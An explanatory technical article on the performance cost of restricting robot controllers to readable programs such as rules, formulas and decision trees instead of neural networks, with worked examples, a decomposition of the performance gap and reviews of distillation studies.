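# The performance cost of restricting robot control to readable programs

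## Robot controllers as programs and as neural networks

A robot controller is the rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. Machine-learning researchers call it a policy. Some policies are programs that a person can read, such as a few if-then rules, a formula, or a short script. Others are neural networks, long chains of multiplications and additions whose thousands (or billions) of coefficients a training algorithm has adjusted until the robot behaved well. Nobody can read a network the way they can read a formula. Requiring a readable program may reduce performance, since the best network might do the job better than any program short enough to follow. The interpretability tax is this loss in performance.

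### The control loop

The usual teaching example is the cart-pole, in which a controller pushes a cart along a frictionless track to keep a freely hinged pole upright on top of it. In the version described in *Cart Pole*, a documentation page for the simulation library Gymnasium, the controller receives four numbers at every step: the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle from vertical and how fast the pole is turning. The controller then pushes the cart left or right, always with the same force. It earns a reward of 1 for each step. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

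Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* describes the resulting loop. The policy receives an observation and outputs an action, the environment returns a new observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends. The total reward from one episode is called the return. For the cart-pole, the return is the number of steps the pole stays up, with a maximum of 500.

Walking and grasping robots run the same loop with harder inputs, such as camera images and noisy joint-sensor readings. Even on a physical cart-pole, a controller can't count on getting four exact numbers. A 1997 university tutorial, CMU and UM's *State-space design for the inverted pendulum*, first designs a controller on the assumption that sensors measure all four. That assumption will probably fail on real hardware, so the tutorial then adds an estimator to reconstruct the missing values. The pole's angle alone is not enough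 for any controller, readable or not, to work out where the cart is.

### One task, three controllers

An evolutionary search by Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, found a controller for the cart-pole that fits in three lines. With angles in radians and positive numbers meaning "to the right", it amounts to this:

```
if angle <= -0.02:               push left
else if turning rate <= -0.30:   push left
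else:                            push right
```

The rule moves the base towards the side on which the top is falling, as a person does when balancing a broom on a palm. The task is symmetric between left and right, but the rule pushes right by default.

The feedback formula is an older form. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, give a one-line program for the same task, which one can rearrange into a weighted sum:

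```
u = 0.16 + 0.31*position + 2.1*velocity + 6.6*angle + 2.3*turning rate
push right if u >= 0, otherwise push left
```

Engineers call the four multipliers gains. Suppose the cart is at rest in the centre and the pole leans left by 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) but is swinging back to the right at 0.2 radians per second. Then u = 0.16 − 0.33 + 0.46 = 0.29, so the formula pushes right, which brakes the swing before the pole overshoots. The three-line rule pushes left in this situation, yet both controllers reach the full 500.

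The gain on the cart's position helps bring the cart back, although its first effect is in the opposite direction. When the cart is too far right, the gain biases the formula towards pushing it further right. This push tips the pole to the left, and the pushes that then catch the pole carry the cart back to the left.

Control engineers normally compute gains instead of searching for them. In the CMU and UM tutorial, the designer chooses how much each kind of error matters, and a standard method called the linear quadratic regulator returns the gains that balance error against effort. The tutorial uses a weight of 1 for the effort of pushing, 5000 for the cart's position and 100 for the pole's angle. The last two are the smallest values tried there that met the design requirements. The resulting law outputs a force of variable size, whereas the Gymnasium task allows only full pushes. Tedrake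 (2009), in course notes from MIT, derives this kind of law by replacing the true equations of motion with a linear approximation around the upright position, so it balances a pole that starts near upright but is not guaranteed to balance one that hangs down.

*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) uses a standard network with two layers of 64 neurons as its neural controller. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the four observations by four weights, adds a constant and squashes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. The second layer does the same to the 64 results of the first. A last step turns the second layer's outputs into a probability for each of the two possible pushes. The network has 4,610 adjustable numbers, compared with two thresholds in the rule and five coefficients in the formula. The network that Shahnazari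 and colleagues trained for comparison has over 30,000 and also scores 500. A reader can print out every number, but no single one corresponds to anything about the pole.

Since all three forms can reach the maximum, the cart-pole is good for vocabulary and useless for measuring a tax.

### Training a neural policy

Reinforcement learning is trial and error. A network with random weights runs in the environment, and the algorithm records what it did and what reward followed. The algorithm then estimates the "advantage" of each action, meaning how much better it turned out than the policy's average prospects in that state. Actions with positive advantage become more probable, those with negative advantage less. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Vos and Verwer build on, adds a brake. Let r be the probability that the updated policy gives to an action, divided by the probability that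 the old policy gave it, and let A be the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( r·A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2)·A )

where "clip" cuts r off at the two limits. Once an action has become 20% more probable, pushing it further earns nothing in that round, so a single lucky episode can't wreck the policy. Vos and Verwer gave their networks 10 million steps of practice per task. Few physical robots would survive that, which is why this kind of training mostly happens in simulation.

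A simulator is always somewhat wrong about friction, masses, motor strength and delays, and a policy can end up depending on the errors. The common remedy is domain randomisation, in which engineers vary these quantities between episodes so that only policies that cope with the whole range score well, and hope that the real robot falls inside the range. The resulting policy is somewhat cautious and rarely the best one for any particular variant, because it has to tolerate them all. Engineers can tune the five numbers of the feedback formula under randomised physics, just as they can train a network, so a comparison that randomises for only one kind of controller mixes the effect of randomisation with the difference between the controllers.

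In imitation learning, a person steers the robot through the task, a computer records the action taken at each observation, and a network learns to predict the action. This is called behaviour cloning, and *Learning Diverse Skills for Behavior Models with Mixture of Experts* (2026) calls it the most widely used approach in robot learning. The training data contain only situations the demonstrator encountered, so a small error may take the learned policy into a situation the data don't cover, where it makes more errors. DAgger, a refinement of behaviour cloning, lets the learned policy control the robot, asks the expert what it would have done in the situations the policy reached, and retrains on those answers. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) found DAgger clearly better than behaviour cloning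 for copying networks into small programs, so the same training methods can produce both neural networks and programs.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are imitation learning at the largest scale. They take camera images and an instruction in words and output robot motions. RT-2, an early VLA, treated control as a language problem and output actions as text tokens. OpenVLA, RDT-1B and π0 followed with large-scale pretraining. According to the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), most VLAs learn from sets of images, language and actions. Developers pretrain them on large mixed collections, including demonstrations from many kinds of robot, then adapt them to one task or machine, sometimes by retraining only the "action head", the last part of the network, which produces the motion. Some teams add reinforcement learning afterwards, or have a VLA direct a separate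 low-level policy. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that VLAs achieve impressive results on tasks full of physical contact, such as folding shirts, but that they can't be interpreted and tend to need more data and retraining for a new environment, a new robot body or a long task.

### Kinds of program

Among the 88 works on interpretable policies counted in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), decision trees are the most common form and equations the least common. Each branching point of a tree compares one measurement with a threshold, and each leaf names an action. Vos and Verwer explain their four-leaf cart-pole tree in a few sentences. If the pole leans and turns to the same side, the controller pushes to that side. If the pole is already swinging back, the controller keeps pushing towards the side on which it leans. A rule list is similar to a tree. The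 computer checks the rules from top to bottom and applies the first one whose conditions hold, or a default if none does.

Formulas and linear laws combine measurements instead of testing them one at a time, as ordinary decision trees do, and for some tasks this matters a great deal. *EVOTER* (2022) reports a cart-pole rule that compares 0.11 times the cart's velocity with 0.87 times the pole's angle. On a graph of velocity against angle, that rule is a slanted line. An ordinary tree can only cut the graph horizontally and vertically, so it has to approximate the line with steps, and a four-level tree in the same paper struggles to do so. Someone who chose trees and saw worse performance might blame readability when the cause was the choice of trees. Oblique trees are a compromise that tests a weighted sum at every branching point. Another is the small language of Hu and colleagues, in which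 a program is a chain of if-else statements with weighted sums as conditions.

As formulas get longer, they start to look like ordinary code. The inverted pendulum controller in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) has the familiar gains, each with a name and a comment (60 on the angle, 3.5 on the turning rate, 1.0 and 0.8 on the cart). It also has special cases, such as an extra weight on the turning rate when the pole's lean is growing and a small bias against flipping direction at every step. All of the code is readable with some patience.

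Model predictive control (MPC) is the most important engineered controller for robots. The engineer writes down a model of the robot's physics, a cost function (say, distance from the target plus energy spent) and limits such as the largest torque each joint may produce. At every step, the controller searches for the sequence of actions over the next second or so that has the lowest predicted cost. It carries out only the first action, observes the result and solves the problem again, which lets it correct for small errors in the model. With a linear model, a quadratic cost, no limits and an infinite horizon, the solution is the feedback formula with fixed gains. MPC is readable in a weaker sense than the three-line rule. A person can check the model, the cost function and the limits, but can't easily trace by hand why the solver chose a particular torque.

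Scripts that call primitives work at a higher level. A primitive is a ready-made function, such as "find this object" or "move the gripper here". In the system of Fu and colleagues, a script for lifting a red cube calls perception functions to locate the cube, and planners or solvers that turn a target position for the hand into joint movements while avoiding collisions. Engineers have written robot programs like this for decades, but the work is slow and the results tend to fit a single task, so Fu and colleagues want language models to write them. Some primitives are neural networks, including the one that outlines objects in an image, so a reader can follow a script's plan without being able to see how the network identifies the cube.

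### Why people want programs

Hu and colleagues write that people can interpret a program policy, edit it and verify that it is correct. For example, a reader can see the bias in the lopsided cart-pole rule from its text, but finding the same bias in a network takes experiments. If the cart drifts, an engineer can edit one gain and test again without retraining.

Verification means proving that a policy never does a certain thing. For example, Kohler and colleagues describe checking whether a simulated moon lander's policy would thrust downwards in any state close to the ground. A solver either finds such a state or proves that none exists. Solvers can do this for networks too, but in Kohler and colleagues' experiments the time needed rose steeply as the networks grew. Ringer and Tokic (2026) write in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* that networks are typically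 not an option in settings that demand verification and accountability.

Ringer and Tokic add that a program isn't necessarily readable, because the trees that people extract from networks often remain too large to understand. Most researchers therefore set a readability budget, a stated limit on size. Vos and Verwer, for example, allow 16 leaves. The right measure of readability is debatable. Kohler and colleagues separate the effort of working out one action from the effort of reading the whole policy, and these measures can rank policies differently. A deep tree needs only a few comparisons per action, but reading all of it may take longer than reading a very small network.

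### Whether the tax lasts

*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which studies program policies for scheduling problems, argues that interpretability trades off against expected performance because deeper programs make stronger policies but are harder to read. This suggests a lasting performance loss, since any cap on program size rules out some policies, and on a hard enough task some of those will be better. The loss may also grow as more data becomes available. Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026), in *LeRobot*, contrast hand-crafted pipelines with learning methods that improve directly with more data and compute, whereas a tree with 16 leaves can store very little of what it could learn from the extra data.

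Other researchers suspect that most of the performance loss comes from weak search, poor interfaces and unfair tests. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, argue that a small tree with linear conditions can be optimal in mazes. Kohler and colleagues reply that calling something a tree doesn't show that people can understand it, but they also found that simpler policies lost no return on some tasks and occasionally gained some.

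There are also concrete reasons to think the search method is responsible for programs' weaker results. The usual training methods need a policy whose output changes smoothly with its parameters, which is not true of a decision tree or an if-else program. One workaround is to train a smooth approximation and convert it to a discrete program at the end. Hu and colleagues show a case where performance collapsed at the conversion and did not recover with further training. Such a collapse does not show how well the best available program would perform. The interface also matters. When Fu and colleagues replaced convenient primitives with basic ones, language models wrote less successful scripts for the same tasks. Unfair tests can favour either side, because a program looks better against a hastily trained network, and a network trained for 10 million steps looks better against a program tuned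 for an afternoon.

If requiring readability itself limits performance, the gap between programs and neural networks should persist even with better search and richer interfaces, and widen as tasks get harder. If the gap comes mainly from poor search and limited interfaces, it should close as they improve. This comparison is only informative if the programs stay the same size, because a program can also catch up with a network by growing until nobody can read it.

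## The parts of the performance gap

Researchers who compare a program policy with a neural policy usually report one number, the network's average return minus the program's. The readability budget, the interface, the search for the program and the training of the network can all contribute to this measured gap.

### An exact split

Five returns separate these causes. Each is an average over the same task and the same starting conditions.

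- `J_all` is the highest return that any policy could reach with all of the robot's sensors and motors.
- `J_interface` is the highest return that any policy, neural or not, could reach if it saw only a fixed summary of the sensors and could issue only a fixed set of commands.
- `J_program` is the highest return of any program that uses this interface and stays within the readability budget.
- `J_found` is the return of the program that the researchers actually obtained.
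- `J_net` is the return of the network that they trained.

The measured gap then splits as follows.

```
J_net - J_found =   (J_all - J_interface)       interface gap
                  + (J_interface - J_program)   representation gap
                  + (J_program - J_found)       search gap
                  - (J_all - J_net)             the network's own shortfall
```

This is an identity because `J_all`, `J_interface` and `J_program` each appear on the right-hand side once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave the left-hand side. It requires no assumption about the task or the training method. None of the four bracketed differences can be negative. Programs within the budget are a subset of the policies that use the interface, which are a subset of all policies, and narrowing a set can't raise its best return.

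Here is an invented example.

| Return | Value |
|---|---|
| Best achievable by any policy | 100 |
| Best achievable with the interface | 95 |
| Best program within the budget | 92 |
| Program found | 80 |
| Trained network | 90 |

The gap is 5 + 3 + 12 − 10 = 10. A developer who deploys this program instead of this network gives up 10 points, which is the current interpretability tax. This is one form of the alignment tax, the extra performance, money or time that developers give up to build an AI system the safer way. Better search could recover up to 12 points, and recovering all 12 would put the program 2 points ahead of the network. No amount of search at this budget can recover the other 3. The 5 points of the interface gap count toward the tax only if the interface was chosen for readability, as it may be when a short program can't work on raw camera images.

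If the network also has to use the program's interface, the comparison no longer includes the interface gap. The measured gap is then the representation gap plus the search gap, minus the network's distance from `J_interface`. In the example, that is 3 + 12 − 5, which is again 10.

For most robot tasks, such as folding shirts, nobody knows `J_all`, so we can't fill in the split with numbers, but it still helps identify which experiments are informative. Training a network on the program's interface shows roughly how much the interface lowers performance. Searching ten times longer at the same budget can only shrink the search gap, and any return gained is a lower bound on the original gap.

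### When the program comes out ahead

If the network in the example were badly trained and reached only 70, its shortfall would be 30 and the measured gap would be 20 − 30 = −10. The program would score 10 points higher than the network, but the best possible program would still be 3 points short of what the interface allows.

The program can also outperform the network when the test conditions change. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) re-examined an older experiment with a simulated racing car, in which the program switches between simple feedback laws. On the training track, the network lapped in 54 seconds and the program in 61. On two tracks not used in training, the program finished both, while all three trained networks crashed, after an average of 1,608 metres on one track and 1,902 on the other.

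Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the program coped with unseen tracks because it drove slowly, so they retrained the network with half the weight on forward speed. Only 13 of 30 training runs learned to finish the training track, at an average of 77 seconds a lap, but of those 13, 76% also finished one unseen track and 69% the other. They conjecture that the programs would lose their advantage if the search optimised them harder for the training track. If so, the search gap on the training track helped the programs on other tracks. The terms of the split all refer to the same set of conditions, so a program can do worse than the network in the training conditions and better in the test conditions.

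*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* re-evaluates the same racing benchmark and two others, and draws a distinction close to the one between representation gap and search gap. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or outside the conditions covered in training.) A class of policies is expressive enough if it includes one that works under the new conditions, and that policy is discoverable if the learning method can find it. In the cases studied, programs and networks were both expressive enough, but the networks' training had to be changed before it found the right policies. A network's shortfall can likewise come from poor design or poor training, which the split above doesn't separate.

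Rajabpour and colleagues, citing earlier work by Qiu and Zhu, use the term "representation gap" differently, to mean a program's inability to represent the policy of the network it is supposed to copy. That is a stricter test than the one here, because a program that can't copy the network may still match its return. For example, the three-line cart-pole rule can't represent the feedback formula, yet it earns the same return.

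### Why the budget has to be stated

Whether the performance cost is intrinsic to readable programs depends on the limit set on program length, because a network is itself a program. Kohler and colleagues "unfold" policies into plain Python, with every operation written out in sequence. Vos and Verwer's cart-pole network would unfold into roughly 4,500 multiplications. With no limit on length, the set of programs includes every policy that a computer can run, so the representation gap is zero.

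Limiting a program's length isn't enough, since a single line can call a trained network. The budget must also limit which constructs a program may use. Weighted sums, loops and memory of past observations all affect what a short program can do.

The representation gap never increases as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every program that a smaller one did. On the cart-pole, the gap reaches zero with a budget of two threshold tests. For other tasks, it matters how quickly the gap falls, and in particular whether it gets close to zero while a person can still read the program.

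Unlike the representation gap, the search gap may well grow with the budget, since there are more programs to search. Published trade-off curves plot the programs that researchers found, so they include the search gap. On the video game Pong, Kohler and colleagues observed that a policy needed a minimum level of readability to solve the game at all. A representation gap can't explain that result, because a larger Python program could do anything that a small one does. The larger policies must have come out of training worse than they needed to be.

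Exact search can find the best tree for small problems. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) introduces OMDT, a method that does this, and compares its trees with those of VIPER, which distils a tree from a stronger policy. (A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states.) If OMDT proves its tree optimal, the difference in return between the two trees is VIPER's search gap, and the difference between OMDT's tree and the best unrestricted policy is the representation gap. With a two-hour limit, OMDT found optimal or high-quality trees at depth 3. At depth 4, it would have needed more time to improve on VIPER's trees in three of the environments.

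*SPOT* (2025) addresses this bottleneck with branch-and-bound, a search method that discards whole groups of trees after proving that none of them can be the best. Both methods need a fully specified decision problem, which isn't available for a robot hand touching unfamiliar objects.

### The price of interpretability

The closest published counterpart to the representation-gap curve comes from prediction, not control. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, give every model m a cost c(m), such as its average squared error, and an interpretability loss L(m), which is larger for models that are harder to read. They then solve

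minimise c(m) subject to L(m) ≤ ℓ

for every level ℓ. The resulting curve is the price of interpretability. If one reads "model" as "policy" and "cost" as "minus the return", ℓ is the readability budget and the curve gives `J_program` at every budget.

In the simplest version, L counts the steps needed to build the model, where each step sets a coefficient in a linear model or adds a split to a tree. The main example predicts the average test scores of Californian schools. A model that uses only the share of pupils with subsidised lunches has an error of 0.122, and the optimum is 0.095. Adding the district's average income, correcting the lunch coefficient, adding the share of English learners and adding spending per pupil reduces the error to 0.097, so these four readable steps achieve most of the possible improvement. However, all the models here are linear, so the example compares short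 linear models with long ones and doesn't show how much a neural network would have gained.

Bertsimas and colleagues also argue that counting steps is too crude because it ignores what a reader learns along the way. In their toy example, a child's age is 2.12 times height minus 0.94 times weight (on normalised scales), with an error of 0.25. A reader who starts with the height term has a partial model with an error of 1.13. A reader who starts with the weight term has one with an error of 4.74, worse than the 2.04 of a model with no terms, because heavier children are usually older and the weight term has a minus sign. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore use a refined loss that adds up the errors of all the partial models. Controllers have the same problem, as the cart-pole formula's gain on the cart's position looks like a mistake to anyone who hasn't yet read the gains on the pole.

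In their setting, a standard solver took about five seconds to find the provably best ten-step sequence for a data set of 100 occupations and six features, and a quick heuristic came within 0.02% of it in a few milliseconds. The search gap is close to zero for linear models of this size, so the tradeoff curve can be read without correcting for it. In control, the search gap is seldom small enough to ignore.

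The maze proof in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* extends the idea to control, and it shows why it matters whether a size limit applies to a tree's depth or its leaves. For k rectangular obstacles in d dimensions, some optimal policy is a tree with weighted-sum tests and a depth of order log k + 2^d. In two dimensions, the obstacles' edges are extended to form a grid, and the tree finds the robot's cell by repeated halving. With 50 obstacles whose edges don't line up, this takes about 14 comparisons, but the grid has around 10,000 cells, each with its own branch. A depth limit that allows this tree causes no loss of performance, while a limit of 16 leaves would rule the tree out. The 2^d term also grows quickly, reaching 131,072 at 17 dimensions, the number of state variables in a standard simulated running robot. The theorem gives only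 an upper bound on depth, so shallower trees may exist, but it gives no reason to expect them.

### Rudin's argument and its premises

The best-known argument against assuming any performance gap is in the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin writes that for structured data with meaningful features, the kind that fits in a table, complex and simple classifiers often show no significant difference after preprocessing, though she doesn't claim that a trade-off never occurs. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict re-offending and that draws on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier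 offences had similar error rates.

She gives several reasons, and they don't all survive the move to robots.

Meaningful features are available when the interface supplies them. Joint angles and velocities are as meaningful as a person's age, but pixels aren't, and Rudin herself concedes that deep learning has brought major performance gains in computer vision. She adds that vision networks can be somewhat interpretable if they compare parts of an image with learned examples, but such networks are not program policies.

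Another reason is that a readable model helps people improve the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. Similarly, an engineer could plausibly read a robot's program, notice a missing measurement and add it to the interface. A network can use the new measurement too, however, so adding it raises the returns of both the program and the network and may not change the gap.

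Rudin's technical reason is the "Rashomon set", her term for all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. Many models can fit finite data about equally well, so the set is often large, and a large set probably contains a simple model. The same reasoning applies to a policy learned from a few hundred human demonstrations, but not to one trained in a simulator, which can always produce more data. In a simulator, slack in the task may take the place of finite data when very different behaviours earn the same return. The maze proof relies on this slack. A robot that moves in grid steps loses nothing by going right and then up instead of up and then right, so the proof can use a shortest route that a tree can describe. Balancing a pole also leaves slack because the score is capped at 500, but a race against the clock leaves much less.

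Control also adds difficulties that a table doesn't have. Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, studied tree policies for deciding over time which patients keep a ventilator. The best tree may depend on where the process began, and even on the history, whereas the best action in a state doesn't depend on the start if the policy can take any form. A leaf gives the same action to many states, so the best action for that leaf depends on how often each state comes up, which depends on the start. A robot that usually starts from rest and one that usually starts mid-stride could therefore have different best programs, and different representation gaps, on the same task. Finding the best tree is also at least as hard as finding the best classification tree, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known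 method stays fast as the problem grows.

Rudin asks whether logical models perform poorly because the algorithm failed to optimise (search gap) or because the constraints were too tight (representation gap). She also questions whether it is fair to compare CART, a tree-building algorithm from 1984, with a deep network from 2018. Kohler and colleagues built their trees with a default version of CART, so their results for trees probably include some search gap.

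According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. A long, unsuccessful search for a good program would not meet that standard, because it does not show how much of the loss is search gap. The proof would need an upper bound on `J_program`, which nobody knows how to calculate for most robots.

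## Decision trees and rule lists copied from neural controllers

Researchers usually make a decision-tree controller by training a neural network and then copying its behaviour into a tree, a procedure called distillation. The loss in performance is easy to measure because both controllers run on the same task and the researcher chooses the size of the tree. The loss is small on simple control tasks and large on simulated running robots.

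### Copying a network step by step

Kohler and colleagues describe the procedure as a loop, with the network as the teacher and the tree as the student.

1. Run the teacher on the task and record every state it visits, together with the action it takes there.
2. Fit a tree to these pairs. The fitting algorithm tries thresholds on every measurement, keeps the test that best separates the teacher's actions, and repeats this within each branch until the tree reaches its size limit.
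3. Run the student and record the states it visits, but label each one with the action the teacher would have taken.
4. Add the new pairs to the old ones, fit a new tree to all of them, and return to step 3.

Stopping after step 2 gives behaviour cloning, and the full loop is DAgger. Steps 3 and 4 add examples of recovering from mistakes, which a good teacher's own runs rarely contain. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026) instead obtains these examples by adding random noise to the teacher's actions, which pushes it into near-failures, and recording how it recovers.

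Writing the path to each leaf of a decision tree as a separate rule turns the tree into a rule list, so a list with one rule per leaf can do whatever the tree can.

A small tree can't reproduce every decision of a large network, so it matters which ones it gets wrong. In 2018 Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama addressed this in VIPER, which later papers still use as a baseline. VIPER gives each state s the weight

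w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the return that the teacher expects from s onwards, Q(s, a) is the return it expects if it first takes action a, and the minimum is over all actions. Suppose that, with the pole upright, pushing left leads to a return of 480 and pushing right to 479, while with the pole about to fall the two returns are 470 and 10. (These numbers are invented.) The weights are 1 and 460, so the fitting algorithm will sacrifice many states of the first kind to get one of the second kind right. With two actions, the weight is exactly what a mistake costs. With more, it is the cost of the worst mistake, which overstates the harm of mild ones.

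The weighting needs a value for every possible action, so it works for "left or right" but not directly for a motor that accepts any torque. Kohler and colleagues therefore used it only for tasks with a short list of actions, and distilled the simulated robots' controllers without it. The weighting also seems to matter less for small trees, where Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, found that VIPER performed similarly with and without it. They add that VIPER's own trees had around 1,000 nodes, which suits automatic verification but not reading.

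### Returns of the copies

Kohler and colleagues copied existing neural networks into about 40,000 small policies, which were linear policies, ordinary and oblique trees with 4 to 128 nodes, and very small neural networks. The tasks were eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games in which the policy receives the positions of objects instead of pixels. On the classic problems, the small policies almost always matched the original networks. On the robots and games, they fell short on average even with the best copying method, and no small policy solved the game Seaquest, where the policy receives 180 measurements.

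The 2026 pruning study by Ringer and Tokic gives returns task by task. Each tree could have up to 1,024 leaves.

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm) | −84 | −86 |
| Pendulum | −174 | −207 |
| Swimmer (two joint motors) | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar lander, engines on or off | 149 | 233 |
| Lunar lander, adjustable thrust | 262 | 236 |
| HalfCheetah (running, six joint motors) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
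| Walker2d (walking, six joint motors) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees kept 56% of the network's return on HalfCheetah and 46% on Walker2d. The Walker2d tree walked well in some episodes and badly in others, and its return had a standard deviation of 1,061. Trees don't always struggle with jointed robots, as the Swimmer result shows.

Counting only "solved" tasks can hide losses of this size. Kohler and colleagues report that fairly readable policies can solve HalfCheetah, but their threshold is a return of 3,000, about a third of what Ringer and Tokic's network achieves. On Walker2d, Ringer and Tokic set the threshold at 1,500 and Kohler and colleagues at 2,000, so a tree with a return between the two would solve the task in only one of the studies.

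On the lunar lander with on-off engines, the tree beat the network it had copied. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the teacher was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. Each leaf takes the teacher's most common action over a whole region, which may have smoothed out some of the teacher's erratic choices. But the teacher was also weak. It scored 149, well below the 200 that counts as solving the task, and this shortfall was larger than the tree's total loss.

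Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees. Their best method counts how often each node is used while the tree controls the task, removes a batch of the least-used ones, and runs the tree again. If the return falls too far, it halves the batch and tries removing each half separately, because some rarely used nodes handle emergencies. On the lander with adjustable thrust, the return was 236 with 1,024 leaves, 219 with 654, 164 with 126 and 206 with 32.

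The representation gap can't grow with the budget, so if the averages are accurate, at least 42 points of the 126-leaf tree's loss came from the search gap. The averages are noisy, though, with standard deviations of around 100 points between episodes. The figures still suggest that the readable tree loses little performance on this task, since it gets 87% of the large tree's return with 3% of the leaves.

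Ringer and Tokic attribute the loss on the running robots to the limit of 1,024 leaves, but some of it may also be search gap. In their description, the teacher generates the training pairs, as in behaviour cloning, so DAgger might have found better trees.

### The number of leaves a smooth command needs

Kohler and colleagues tried to use a task's properties to predict how simple its good policies would be, and found that the number of measurements mattered most. For decision trees, the reason is geometric. The calculation below does not come from any of the cited papers.

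Take the linear law u = k(x1 + ... + xd), where each of the d measurements runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a tree has to stay within an error e of u everywhere. Each test compares one measurement with a threshold, so each leaf covers a box, and it outputs one constant. Inside a box with sides s1 to sd, u varies by k(s1 + ... + sd). A constant can be within e of all those values only if

k(s1 + ... + sd) ≤ 2e

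For a given sum of sides, a box has the largest volume when all its sides are equal. A leaf can therefore cover a volume of at most (2e/dk)^d. The whole range of the measurements has a volume of 2^d, so the tree needs at least

2^d / (2e/dk)^d = (dk/e)^d leaves.

With k = 1 and e = 0.1, this gives the following numbers.

| Measurements (d) | Leaves, testing one measurement at a time | Leaves, testing the sum itself | Numbers in the formula |
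|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 400 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | 27,000 | 30 | 3 |
| 4 | 2,560,000 | 40 | 4 |

Part of the growth occurs because u covers a wider range when it has more terms. Shrinking k to 1/d keeps u between −1 and 1, but the bound is then 10^d, which is still 10,000 leaves for four measurements.

A real tree needs fewer leaves than this bound because it only has to cover the states the robot visits. If a balancing robot keeps each of four measurements within a tenth of its range, the bound falls from 2,560,000 to 256. A running robot repeats roughly the same stride, so its states lie near a thin loop in the space of its 17 measurements. The tree also doesn't have to copy the law closely to earn the same return, as the three-line cart-pole rule shows. The bound therefore can't be used to estimate how much return a tree loses on HalfCheetah. It does explain why adding leaves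 helps so little, since with four measurements, doubling their number reduces the smallest possible error by only about 16%.

The third column suggests a remedy: give the tree the right combination of measurements as an extra input. Al-Tamari and Kadour did this for an inverted pendulum whose motor accepts any force between −3 and 3. They added an input called "pole urgency", the pole's angle plus a constant times its turning rate, and distilled a tree with a depth of at most 7. Oblique trees get a similar benefit by forming their own sums of measurements. In both cases, the tree works well because part of the formula is built into it.

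### Chattering

Al-Tamari and Kadour's tree kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, so its return equalled the network's. The network's motor commands were small, smooth corrections, while the tree switched rapidly between pushing left and right, which engineers call chattering.

Chattering occurs because each leaf applies a fixed force. When the pole is almost upright, the right force is close to zero, but the leaf's force is slightly too strong. It carries the pole past a threshold, the next leaf pushes it back, and the pole never settles. Al-Tamari and Kadour, in a master's seminar paper, report a swing of about 0.5 radians to either side. This can't be right, since an episode ends when the pole tilts 0.21 radians, so the size of the oscillation is unclear.

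The return doesn't reflect the jitter, because the task gives one point for every step the pole stays up, no matter how roughly the controller drives the motor. On a physical robot, Al-Tamari and Kadour warn, the jitter could cause severe wear. They suggest smoothing the tree's output with a low-pass filter but leave this to future work. A filter also delays the response, and an unstable robot can be controlled only if the delay is short enough. Another option is to put a small linear formula in each leaf, though Vos and Verwer consider such trees harder to interpret.

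### Whether the copying or the tree causes the loss

The loss in these results may come from copying, and a tree trained directly on the task might do better. A task can have several equally good strategies, and the neural controller may have learned one that is hard for a tree to represent.

*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) reports tasks for which a standard solver computed an optimal policy that no tree of depth 5 could represent, although another optimal policy fitted into a tree of depth 2. Copying the solver's policy into a shallow tree would have lost performance unnecessarily.

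Their tool, DTPAYNT, avoids this by searching over trees directly. It starts with the set of all trees of a given depth and computes the best policy possible when the action in each state can be picked independently from those that some tree in the set allows. This policy is at least as good as any tree in the set. If it is no better than the best tree found so far, the tool discards the set. Otherwise, a logic solver checks whether some tree in the set represents the policy exactly. If one does, it becomes the new best tree. If none does, the tool splits the set in two and repeats the process on each half. When the search runs to the end, the tree it returns is provably the best of that depth.

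In one example, a robot crosses a slippery maze. The best policy of any kind takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps. Because both figures are exact, the half-step difference is purely a representation gap, and a reader may well accept it for a tree with at most four leaves.

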